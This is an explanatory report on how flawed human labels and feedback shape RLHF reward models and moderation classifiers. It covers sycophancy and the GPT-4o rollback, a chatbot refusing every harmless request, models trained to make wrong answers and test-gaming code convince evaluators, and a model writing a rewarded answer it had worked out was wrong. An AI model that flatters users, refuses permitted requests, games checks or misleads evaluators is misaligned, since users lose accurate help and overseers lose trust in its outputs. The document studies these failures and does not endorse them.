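Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The poor result from training only on answers with full agreement is weak evidence for this, because raters disagreed on about 85% of answers, which may have left only around 260 of the 1,761 to train on. Averaging also did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average doesn't show whether people disagreed. The advantage of using several raters may come mainly from placing each answer more precisely on the scale. The gap between 0.229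 and 0.146 is the fairest evidence that extra raters helped, because averaging and taking the first person's rating both leave one label per answer.

Reducing the five-point scale to two options, which also removed the neutral ratings, cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. Developers who keep only the winner of each comparison may see a similar loss, but this is an inference from a different kind of label.

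### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A reward model with a slight bias can produce a chatbot with a strong one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain this with a standard formula for the ideal result of training:

new share of an answer ∝ starting share × exp(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is the strength of optimisation, which rises as the developer reduces the penalty for departing from the starting model. Suppose the chatbot begins by giving the short correct answer and the long weak one equally often. The table shows how often it would give the short one after training on the three sets of labels from the opening example.

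| Strength of optimisation (β) | Careful labels only | 30% coin flips | 30% always pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 60.5% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 87% | 78% | 37% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 98.6% | 14% |

At a strength of 1, the chatbot reproduces the split among the labels. As the strength rises, it gives the higher-scoring answer more often. This almost cancels the effect of the coin flips, because they shrink the leading answer's margin without reversing it. But it also turns a 54.5% majority for the long answer into 86% of what users see.

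Real training has many more than two possible answers, and a reward model will score some of them very inaccurately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They also used a large reward model in place of people, to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these, then used the smaller models either to train a chatbot or to pick the best of its many answers.

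The small models' scores kept rising as optimisation continued. The true score rose at first and then fell. For picking the best of many answers, the true gain followed the curve

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the output has moved from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when d reaches a / 2b, and at twice that value it is back to zero. A developer who watched only the small model's score would see no sign of trouble. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage.

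Human error did not contribute to this result, because the labels always favored the answer the large model scored higher. The small models were imperfect because they were small and had limited data, and flawed labels would add to the problem.

Gao and colleagues also worked out the effect of independent random error alone. If errors in the scores vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 4 points above average will be only 2 points better on average. True quality would rise half as much as the score, but it would still rise with optimisation. Since the true score actually fell, something worse than independent random error must have been involved. One possibility is that the small models gave high scores to answers unlike any they had learned from.

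Aouad and colleagues recount later findings that true quality also rises and then falls with methods that don't use a separate reward model, and that combining several reward models can reduce the problem. In their own theory, the distance that optimisation can usefully move a chatbot from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the labels increases that distance very little. They found the best stopping point in each experiment by looking at the true score, which a developer working with real raters can't do.

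### Agreeable and confident answers

Raters are known to favour some answers for bad reasons. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. It also cites a study in which a model that learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer, lower-quality answers. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Sharma and colleagues found that raters in existing preference data were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views.

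Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimisation, training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections do. The effect also depends on the starting model, because training has nothing to amplify if the chatbot never agrees with a particular false belief beforehand.

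Under strong optimisation, an answer type's average score can be misleading. Suppose a chatbot starts by agreeing with a user's mistake half the time. Every correction scores 1 point. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0, but 1% are so charming that they score 5. At an optimisation strength of 0.5, the chatbot agrees only about 40% of the time, so a developer who tested it this early in training would conclude that the reward model favours honesty. At a strength of 1 it agrees 48% of the time, and at 2 it agrees 97% of the time, almost always with one of the charming answers.

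Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on several models and datasets, after adding biases to the preferences. They found that reward models scored agreement higher on a nontrivial share of benchmark prompts, and that the gap in scores predicted whether the chatbot became more or less sycophantic. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent sycophancy from increasing while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. In practice, a developer would need a way to tell when the user is wrong, or the penalty could discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right.

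The theory applies to answers that sound certain or run long just as it does to answers that agree with the user. Researchers have to measure whether raters favour certainty or length strongly enough to produce the same effect, for each group of raters and each kind of task.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to notice, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote short programs.

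The researchers trained the first model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. The other had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages. There weren't enough human labels for programming, so the model earned a reward when its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the study's evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

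The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, so the study doesn't show what happens when a developer trains on rushed labels.

After RLHF, evaluators approved more answers, but the models were barely more accurate. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With the task-specific reward, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and for programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

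The trained models' mistakes looked more convincing. Some answers included invented statistics that supported the wrong choice. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one case, a program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's more readable attempt failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

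In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the earlier paper's code and found that it cut each passage to a small fraction of its length during training. According to a check with GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened passages. The reward models never received the passage. Because the chatbot usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, training could reward little except persuasive argument. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

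Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the original shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall. They repeated only one of the three experiments and left out the part with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes would have been more convincing.

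Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The second point is a reasonable description of many raters, but in their paper they had presented the setup as ordinary practice and hadn't mentioned either choice.

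The study remains good evidence that training can make mistakes more persuasive when the reward can't depend on the truth, but not of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The correction also suggests that training on imperfect preferences might still improve accuracy a great deal if both the chatbot and the reward model have the information they need. Labelers would similarly need enough time and context to check an answer, which a YouTube reviewer paid for five minutes of a three-hour video doesn't have.

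### Linking working conditions to kinds of error

Conditions that many labelers share are more dangerous than individual lapses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that strain could affect preference labels when workers move between disturbing safety work and ordinary comparisons, or when the comparisons themselves contain distressing material. If strain pushed judgments in one direction for long enough, averaging the labels would not remove the effect, even if the raters never influenced one another.

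Shared conditions can also correlate raters' errors, which makes a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of 100 raters have a correlation of 0.1, their average is about as precise as that of nine independent raters.

Most of the links in the table below are inferences from moderation, workers' accounts or experiments on other tasks.

| Working condition | Error it probably adds | Evidence |
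|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Mostly random | Meta blamed fatigue for some failed appeals. The effect on preference labels is an inference. |
| Too little time | Random if labelers guess, systematic if they rely on length or confidence | Workers report the pressure. Its effect on the direction of their labels is an inference. |
| A badly drafted guideline | Systematic | Individual moderation cases document it. It should apply directly to safety labels, and applying it to preference labels is an inference. |
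| Audits by a reviewer with a mistaken view | Systematic | Inference from the incentive to match the reviewer. |
| Pay only for finding a violation | Systematic, towards reporting harm | Inference from one worker's account. |
| Raters from a narrow group | Systematic | Ali and colleagues measured the effect in trained models. |
| Distress | Could be either | A hypothesis in both fields. |

A software default can also produce systematic error. In the Somaliland case, whenever the fault closed a task automatically, the removal stayed in place. If a rating tool recorded "A is better" whenever a task timed out, the reward model might learn nothing from those labels as long as the tool ordered the answers randomly. But if the tool always put the newer model's answer first, those labels would favour the newer model.

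None of the experiments described here changed labelers' working conditions and then trained models on the resulting labels. A developer could do this fairly cheaply. It could randomly give raters either one minute or ten for the same pairs of answers, train a reward model on each set of labels, and have well-informed experts judge the answers each model prefers. If the rushed labels only added random error, training on more of them should close most of the gap in quality between the two models' preferred answers. If the gap stayed the same as the number of labels grew, the reward model would have learned a bias from the rushed labels.

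## Faults in released systems that were traced to labels

In a few cases, investigators have blamed a released system's misbehaviour at least partly on human labels or feedback. Unlike researchers running an experiment, who choose the labels and then examine the resulting model, these investigators have to work backwards from the behaviour to its cause, often without seeing the training data.

### Toxicity scores and dialect

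Perspective API, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scores text for toxicity. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. Speakers of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, don't find the second sentence toxic.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, attributed such errors partly to the people who label training data. Jigsaw had trained the tool on labels from crowd workers, who saw the text but not who had written it. The researchers used software to estimate how likely each tweet in two other labeled collections was to be in African American English. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in a collection of about 25,000 tweets, and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in one of about 100,000.

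The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the labelers had not called offensive, the first classifier called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Among tweets not labeled abusive, the second classifier called 26.0% and 4.5% abusive, respectively. These error rates were calculated by taking the crowd workers' labels as correct, and some of the errors may be tweets labeled as hate speech, a separate category, that the classifiers called offensive or abusive. On a different set of tweets, both classifiers were more than twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English.

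The best evidence that the labelers contributed comes from a test that changed their instructions. Three separate groups of crowd workers labeled the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. When the tweets were in African American English, the first group judged that they could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure was 33.1% for the group that saw the dialect and 30.1% for the group that saw the likely race.

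However, the instructions also told the second and third groups that certain words are less toxic when members of a minority use them. The instructions warned that workers whose answers were very different from "what we're looking for" might get less work. Some labelers may have just complied, as raters learn to match an auditor. The test therefore shows that context changes labels, but it doesn't show which labels are right. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on the new labels to see whether it would be less biased.

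The way researchers collected the tweets could also have caused the bias. They built the smaller collection by searching for about 1,000 terms from a hate speech database. If such a search finds African American English mainly through swear words, a classifier will associate the dialect with offence even if every label is fair. But the larger collection, gathered differently, had a similar correlation, and almost all the correlations remained when Sap and colleagues left out any single word. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same bias in classifiers trained on five collections. The later study that linked harsher ratings of the dialect to labelers' racist beliefs also suggests that sampling was not the only cause.

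All of this assumes that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence is also weaker for Perspective, the released tool, than for the researchers' own classifiers. Perspective's scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labeled collections, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets. A low correlation doesn't rule out serious errors on particular phrases, but the tool's bias may have mattered less in everyday conversation than in text full of swear words.

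### Newer systems and the same language

Jigsaw's Perspective API will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its competitors have similar faults. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services flagged too much harmless content about Black people and too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves. They also missed hate speech that avoided obvious words. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

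Language models have this problem too. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing slurs, each labeled by at least five members of the relevant community. Kappa between a model and the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was zero or below for nearly every model, which means agreement was no better than chance. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

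The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The labelers assumed that each author belonged to the community, which a model can't infer from the text alone. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, and most of the models were about two years old. Adding definitions of reclaimed use to the instructions improved some models and made others worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved because it gave lower scores to all the posts, including the derogatory ones.

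Neither study establishes that human labels caused these errors. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite an earlier test in which four classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. They think the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. If so, a classifier could misjudge reclaimed slurs even when every label was correct.

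*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for dialect bias, using software to rewrite the prompts and answers of a standard test into African American English. The models chose the preferred answer about 4 percentage points less often than with the original text, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also gave the rewritten answers lower scores.

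The results were different for real dialect texts that people had translated into mainstream English. Nine models scored the dialect higher than the translations, six scored it lower, and two showed no significant difference. So the low scores in the first test may partly reflect awkward machine translation. Mire and colleagues did not examine the raters' labels, and the models may simply have seen too little of the dialect in their earlier training.

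### Overcautious refusals at OpenAI

In an experiment at OpenAI, a chatbot trained partly on human safety data refused every harmless request in an evaluation. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe the problem and warn that raters with incomplete instructions may fall back on "personal biases". Those biases can make a model overcautious or judgmental towards users.

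Mu and colleagues give an example in which raters ranked answers to messages about self-harm. Some preferred answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. A reward model trained on such rankings could learn to score answers higher for including the number. But the paper mentions this in a single sentence, without saying how many raters did it or whether a trained model learned the same preference, and it doesn't attribute the fault to any released system.

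The researchers instead attributed the chatbot's refusal of everything to a shortage of bad refusals in the training data. For each prompt, raters had collected four answers and scored them from 1 to 7. They had to make the answers diverse, but did not have to include a refusal for every harmless prompt. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal with a low score, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model therefore scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers.

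Every score in that dataset could have been correct, because the fault was in which answers the raters had scored. Neither Meta's auditors, checking a moderator's decisions one at a time, nor a vendor checking individual labels would find such a fault. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to make the chatbot refuse everything.

Mu and colleagues fixed this by replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal and training again. The new model no longer refused everything, which is good evidence that the missing examples had caused the problem. When researchers on the team judged its answers, it still refused about 15% of harmless prompts, compared with 2% for a model trained only on helpfulness data. It gave no unsafe answers in that evaluation, while the helpfulness model gave them about 6% of the time.

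The raters had detailed guidelines and months of experience with similar prompts, so their own caution might explain some of the remaining refusals. The mix of training prompts might also explain some. In later runs that used written rules instead of the raters' safety labels, the researchers could get fewer unsafe answers but more unnecessary refusals by changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts. They also found that a model trained on outdated safety labels refused too often. Those labels may have been right under the guideline then in force, like labels made under Facebook's old ban on the word "shahid".

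OpenAI made a similar admission in its 2023 safety report on GPT-4. It wrote that its models sometimes behaved badly on prompts where "instructions to labelers were underspecified", and that an early version of GPT-4 tended to refuse innocuous requests. By this account, the people who wrote the instructions were more at fault than the labelers.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

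OpenAI first explained the problem in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

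Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward gives 1 point to an answer that corrects a user's mistake and 0 to one that agrees with it, and two new rewards do the opposite. If the developer adds one new reward with 30% of the total weight, the correction still scores higher, 0.7 to 0.3. If it adds both at 30% each, the main reward keeps only 40% of the weight, and the agreeable answer scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4.

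OpenAI ran no test for sycophancy before the launch, and the results of its general behaviour tests looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers and how much people use the product. If users reward flattery, a trial that relies on their ratings will favour a flattering model, just as a test set with biased labels favours a biased reward model.

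Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison criticised OpenAI's first account as "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* he compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

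Unlike paid raters, users choose whether to click thumbs-up, follow no guideline, and usually judge one answer without seeing an alternative. Nobody audits their clicks, and they may have a personal reason to enjoy agreement when the answer is about their own plans or relationships. But users know what they wanted from the conversation, which a rater has to guess, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

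Thumbs-up ratings are more like user reports on social media than like professional moderation. Both are voluntary and depend on who feels strongly enough to click. But platforms mainly use reports to decide what to review, while a reward based on thumbs-up ratings trains the model on users' reactions without a moderator checking them first.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, especially since laboratory studies had already found that raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. But the company called it an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up reward. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which had caused the problem. OpenAI thought memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

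### Goblins and a wrong answer

Two later cases also involve faults in training signals, but nobody has shown that human labelers were responsible. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to put goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1.

The investigators found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which could explain part of the difference, so the investigators also compared answers to the same tasks that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher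 scores to the answers that mentioned them.

During training, mentions of goblins rose by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, so the habit had spread. OpenAI thinks it spread further when the company used models' answers as examples for later training. OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether the reward came from human labels, an AI judge or something else. A human preference could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to trace than a word like "goblin", which software can count.

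The other case involves a math problem with a wrong answer in the training data. Papirus reports second-hand, in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, that Anthropic's model repeatedly worked out the right answer, 24, but wrote 48, the answer that training had rewarded. A gold question with a mistaken answer has a similar effect. Papirus doesn't say whether the wrong answer came from a person, a program or another model.

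### How far a fault can be traced

To attribute a fault to human labels, investigators need to show that the labels are biased in one direction, that the model learned the same bias, and that retraining the model on corrected labels reduces the fault. Sap and colleagues showed the first two for their own classifiers. OpenAI's researchers came closest to showing the third when they added the missing refusals, but this filled a gap in the data rather than correcting raters' opinions. OpenAI has published its reasoning about GPT-4o, but not the data others would need to check it.

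Developers are also more likely to trace faults that are easy to notice or count. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and OpenAI's staff could count mentions of goblins. A chatbot that was slightly too cautious about medicine, or slightly too impressed by long answers, might never prompt an investigation. Even if it did, people outside the company would usually lack the labels, the guideline and the means to retrain the model. Company accounts also depend on what the company is willing to admit, though OpenAI did admit to overriding its testers' doubts.

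Traced faults give only a minimum count of the problems caused by skewed labels or feedback, just as successful appeals give only a minimum count of a platform's wrong decisions. If the diagnoses are right, these faults prove that skewed labels or feedback can affect a model's behaviour, but they don't show how often this happens. Measuring the frequency would also require counting the models that learned from skewed labels without any noticeable fault, and developers have no reason to investigate a model that seems to work. A developer could get a rough estimate by training several small models, each without one source of human feedback, and checking which faults disappear.

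## Tests of ways to get better labels from people

A developer or platform that wants better labels can ask more people, check their work more closely, give them more help or keep a fuller record of their answers. Researchers have tested all of these methods, though often on tasks that only resemble moderation or preference labeling. Some reduce carelessness but don't correct misreadings that labelers share, and a few can replace random errors with systematic ones.

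### Several labelers per item

The usual remedy for random error is to have several people label each item and use the majority label. Suppose three labelers are each independently right 80% of the time. All three are right on 0.8³, or 51.2%, of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is right on 89.6% of items, at up to three times the cost of a single label.

Multiplying the chances like this is valid only if the labelers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that all three misread the same clause of the guideline, so they are all wrong on the same 10% of items, and that their other errors are independent. Each is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right only about 87% of the time. Adding more labelers who misread the clause couldn't raise that above 90%.

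In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured how much extra raters help. They had 475 people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. If raters' errors were independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was well under half as large, probably because some sentences were hard for everyone.

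Repeated labels are most valuable where each verdict decides a case by itself, as in moderation, or where a mistake would distort later measurements, as in a test set. They are less obviously worth the money for training a reward model, which already combines evidence from similar pairs. A developer with a fixed budget may do better to label more pairs than to label the same pairs repeatedly.

A majority's share of the vote can also differ from the probability that it is right. If half of all prompts are harmful and two of the three labelers above call a prompt harmful, they are right 80% of the time, although they cast only 67% of the votes. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average across 39 datasets labeled by people, some of them for toxicity, majorities were right more often than their share of the vote suggested. A developer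 who discards every item with a narrow majority may therefore throw away many correct labels.

### Weighting labelers by their errors

A majority vote counts careful and careless labelers equally. Dawid–Skene, a statistical method from 1979, estimates how each labeler tends to err and weights their votes accordingly. It needs no answer key. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation, which for safety labels works like this:

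1. Make a first guess at the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out each labeler's error rates. Do this separately for harmful and acceptable items, because a labeler may miss a lot of harm but seldom raise a false alarm.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

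Suppose the calculation has settled on these estimates: 30% of prompts are harmful, labeler A flags 90% of the harmful ones, and labelers B and C flag only 50%. All three wrongly flag 5% of the acceptable ones. A calls a new prompt harmful, while B and C call it acceptable. Step 3 multiplies the share of each kind of prompt by each labeler's chance of giving the label they gave:

harmful: 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0675

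acceptable: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0316

The probability that the prompt is harmful is 0.0675 / (0.0675 + 0.0316), or 68%. The method favors A's label over the majority's because A rarely raises a false alarm and the other two often miss real harm. An extension called GLAD also estimates each item's difficulty, so a mistake on an easy item counts more against a labeler.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared majority voting with Dawid–Skene in a simulation with three labels per item. The simulated labelers missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms, and two of the twelve did worse than chance. Majority voting recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. In another version, with no worse-than-chance labelers and no bias towards misses, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to between 3 and 3.5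 percentage points. The simulation also made the labelers' errors independent of one another, as Dawid–Skene assumes.

Singer and colleagues found that, with real labelers, Dawid–Skene's probabilities tend to be too confident, probably in part because the method treats a mistake shared by several people as several independent pieces of evidence. They reduced the problem by averaging its probabilities with the vote shares and then using items with known answers to adjust the result. For majority voting, this lowered the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 12 percentage points to about 8.5.

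Dawid–Skene weighting can make labels worse when raters share an error. If 95% of raters have learned a strict auditor's mistaken reading of a rule, the method will score the other 5% as unreliable and give their votes less weight. With preference labels, it also treats differences in taste as errors, for example when one rater likes short answers and most people like long ones.

The method can use trusted answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, held the labels of a set of gold items fixed and used each labeler's results on those items to set their starting error rates. This can correct a misreading that labelers share, if the people who set the gold labels didn't share it too.

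### Gold questions and the pass mark

Gold questions are meant to catch careless work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested them on preference labels with 90 online raters. Each rater chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. For half the raters, the gold questions looked like any other pair but had a very clear answer. For the other half, the same two pairs included an instruction, such as to select Response 2.

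The disguised checks separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better than the obvious checks did. Raters who passed both disguised checks were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed at least one. With the obvious checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was about 4 points wider with the disguised checks, which is a small difference for groups of 45. The trial shows that gold questions can detect inattention, but it doesn't show whether they detect poor judgment on hard pairs, because the other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers.

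Liu and colleagues used the pairs for which a reward model's confidence was highest as gold questions. This method takes little effort, and they suggest that experts could then screen the candidates. Without that screening, a bias in the reward model could end up in the answer key, and raters who did not share that bias would fail.

If a project has only a few gold questions, raters may also learn to recognise them and share the answers, which lets them pass without working well. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. But more questions create a less obvious problem, which the paper describes using an economic model of a rater who weighs effort against the chance of a bonus.

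For example, suppose the pass mark is 80%. With 10 gold questions, a careful rater who is right 95% of the time passes 99% of the time. If the rater slackens to 88%, the chance of passing falls to 89%, which may be enough to discourage slackening. With 100 questions, a rater who slackens to 88% still passes about 99% of the time. The longer test measures accuracy more precisely, but it also removes the risk of bad luck that gave raters a reason to stay well above the pass mark, so the company has to raise the pass mark too. Even with the best pass mark and bonus, quadrupling the number of questions only slightly more than halves the company's loss from being unable to observe effort directly.

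### Pay and time

Every rater in that trial could earn a bonus, so it doesn't show whether bonuses improve labels. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures, some of them wrong, but presented them as an AI's suggestions. They told half the workers that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of their £1.95 fee. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

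The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter, but the errors that workers missed suggest that they didn't understand the rules for counting emissions. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and only 31% of errors that they needed those rules to recognise. More money won't help someone who is already trying but doesn't understand the rules. In the earlier research that Beck and colleagues describe, some studies found that performance pay increased engagement and others found no effect. Higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels.

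None of this justifies low pay, which affects who takes the work and how long they stay. A bonus for the top tenth is also very different from the threat of suspension, or from a rule that pays for five minutes of a three-hour video.

The evidence on time is weaker. In the emissions study, time spent and accuracy were almost uncorrelated. After the researchers adjusted for workers' backgrounds and other factors, slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. But workers chose their own pace, and a difficult table both slows people down and makes them more likely to be wrong. To find out what a time limit does, researchers would have to assign different limits at random.

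A developer can sometimes get more training data from only slightly more of raters' time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters chose between two answers and marked the passages they liked and disliked in each. This took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for the choice alone. A model then rewrote each disliked passage, which produced about ten training pairs instead of one for 9% more time. Although these pairs are not ten independent judgments, they show which part of an answer the rater objected to. With an ordinary preference label, the reward model might learn to penalize the answer's length instead.

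### Guidelines and research tools

If raters lack knowledge, better information should help more than a bonus. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested this on preference labels and, unusually, measured the effect on trained reward models. The same people checked three similar sets of preference pairs, with a different amount of help for each. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set and averaged each model's scores on several standard tests.

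| Help the raters had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Guidelines and a description of what the task called for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the raters began. The benefit of guidelines alone, 0.7 points, is barely larger than that and could reflect those earlier differences, but the benefit of the full procedure is too large for them to explain. Practice could explain part of it if the raters used the full procedure last. The raters could also consult advanced AI models, so some of the improvement may have come from those models.

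In the same project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model, while adding checked pairs did. Random error alone can't easily explain this, because more data should have reduced its effect.

Detailed guidelines made a much larger difference in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech study, although the study measured how much annotators agreed with each other, not how accurate their labels were. A guideline can't define a good answer to an arbitrary question the way it can define hate speech.

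Some biases are also hard to put into instructions. Lambert mentions raters who let the opening of an answer decide their preference and raters who favour answers that agree with them, and notes that buyers of data seldom think to cover such habits. One proposal is to have someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers, since that person has less reason to enjoy the agreement. However, raters could then no longer hold a live conversation with the model and choose between its replies along the way. The proposal is untested, and whether it would help is still an open question.

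None of these studies compared trained raters with untrained ones, or raters who received feedback with raters who didn't. Vendors' calibration weeks combine training, feedback and changes to the guideline, so an improvement over those weeks can't be attributed to any one of them.

### Panels for disputed posts

Koshy and colleagues built Venire to make Reddit moderators' decisions more consistent. Reviewing every post with a panel would take a lot of moderators' time, so Venire uses a model trained on past decisions to predict how each moderator on the team would vote. It recommends a panel when it predicts that the team will split, or that most of the team would disagree with the decision a moderator has just made. Panel members can't see one another's votes until they have cast their own.

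The researchers first simulated the system using a public dataset with five toxicity ratings for each comment. A comment sent to a panel received a second opinion and, if the first two differed, a third. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. That works out to 1.3 to 1.6 decisions per comment, instead of two to three.

They then repeated the simulation with 200 comments from r/ChangeMyView, which paid participants had judged under the forum's rule against rudeness. This time they had to send about 60% of comments to panels to get the same benefit. The model had less training data, and most of its examples had been judged by only one person, as in a real moderation log. It was 62% accurate at predicting which comments would divide people, about the same as a human rater.

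Panels helped most when the first decision went against the predicted majority, and did little when opinion was evenly divided. If 55% of a team would remove a comment, a random panel of three will remove it 57% of the time, compared with 55% for a single moderator. Such cases need a clearer rule, and a panel may at least alert the team to that need.

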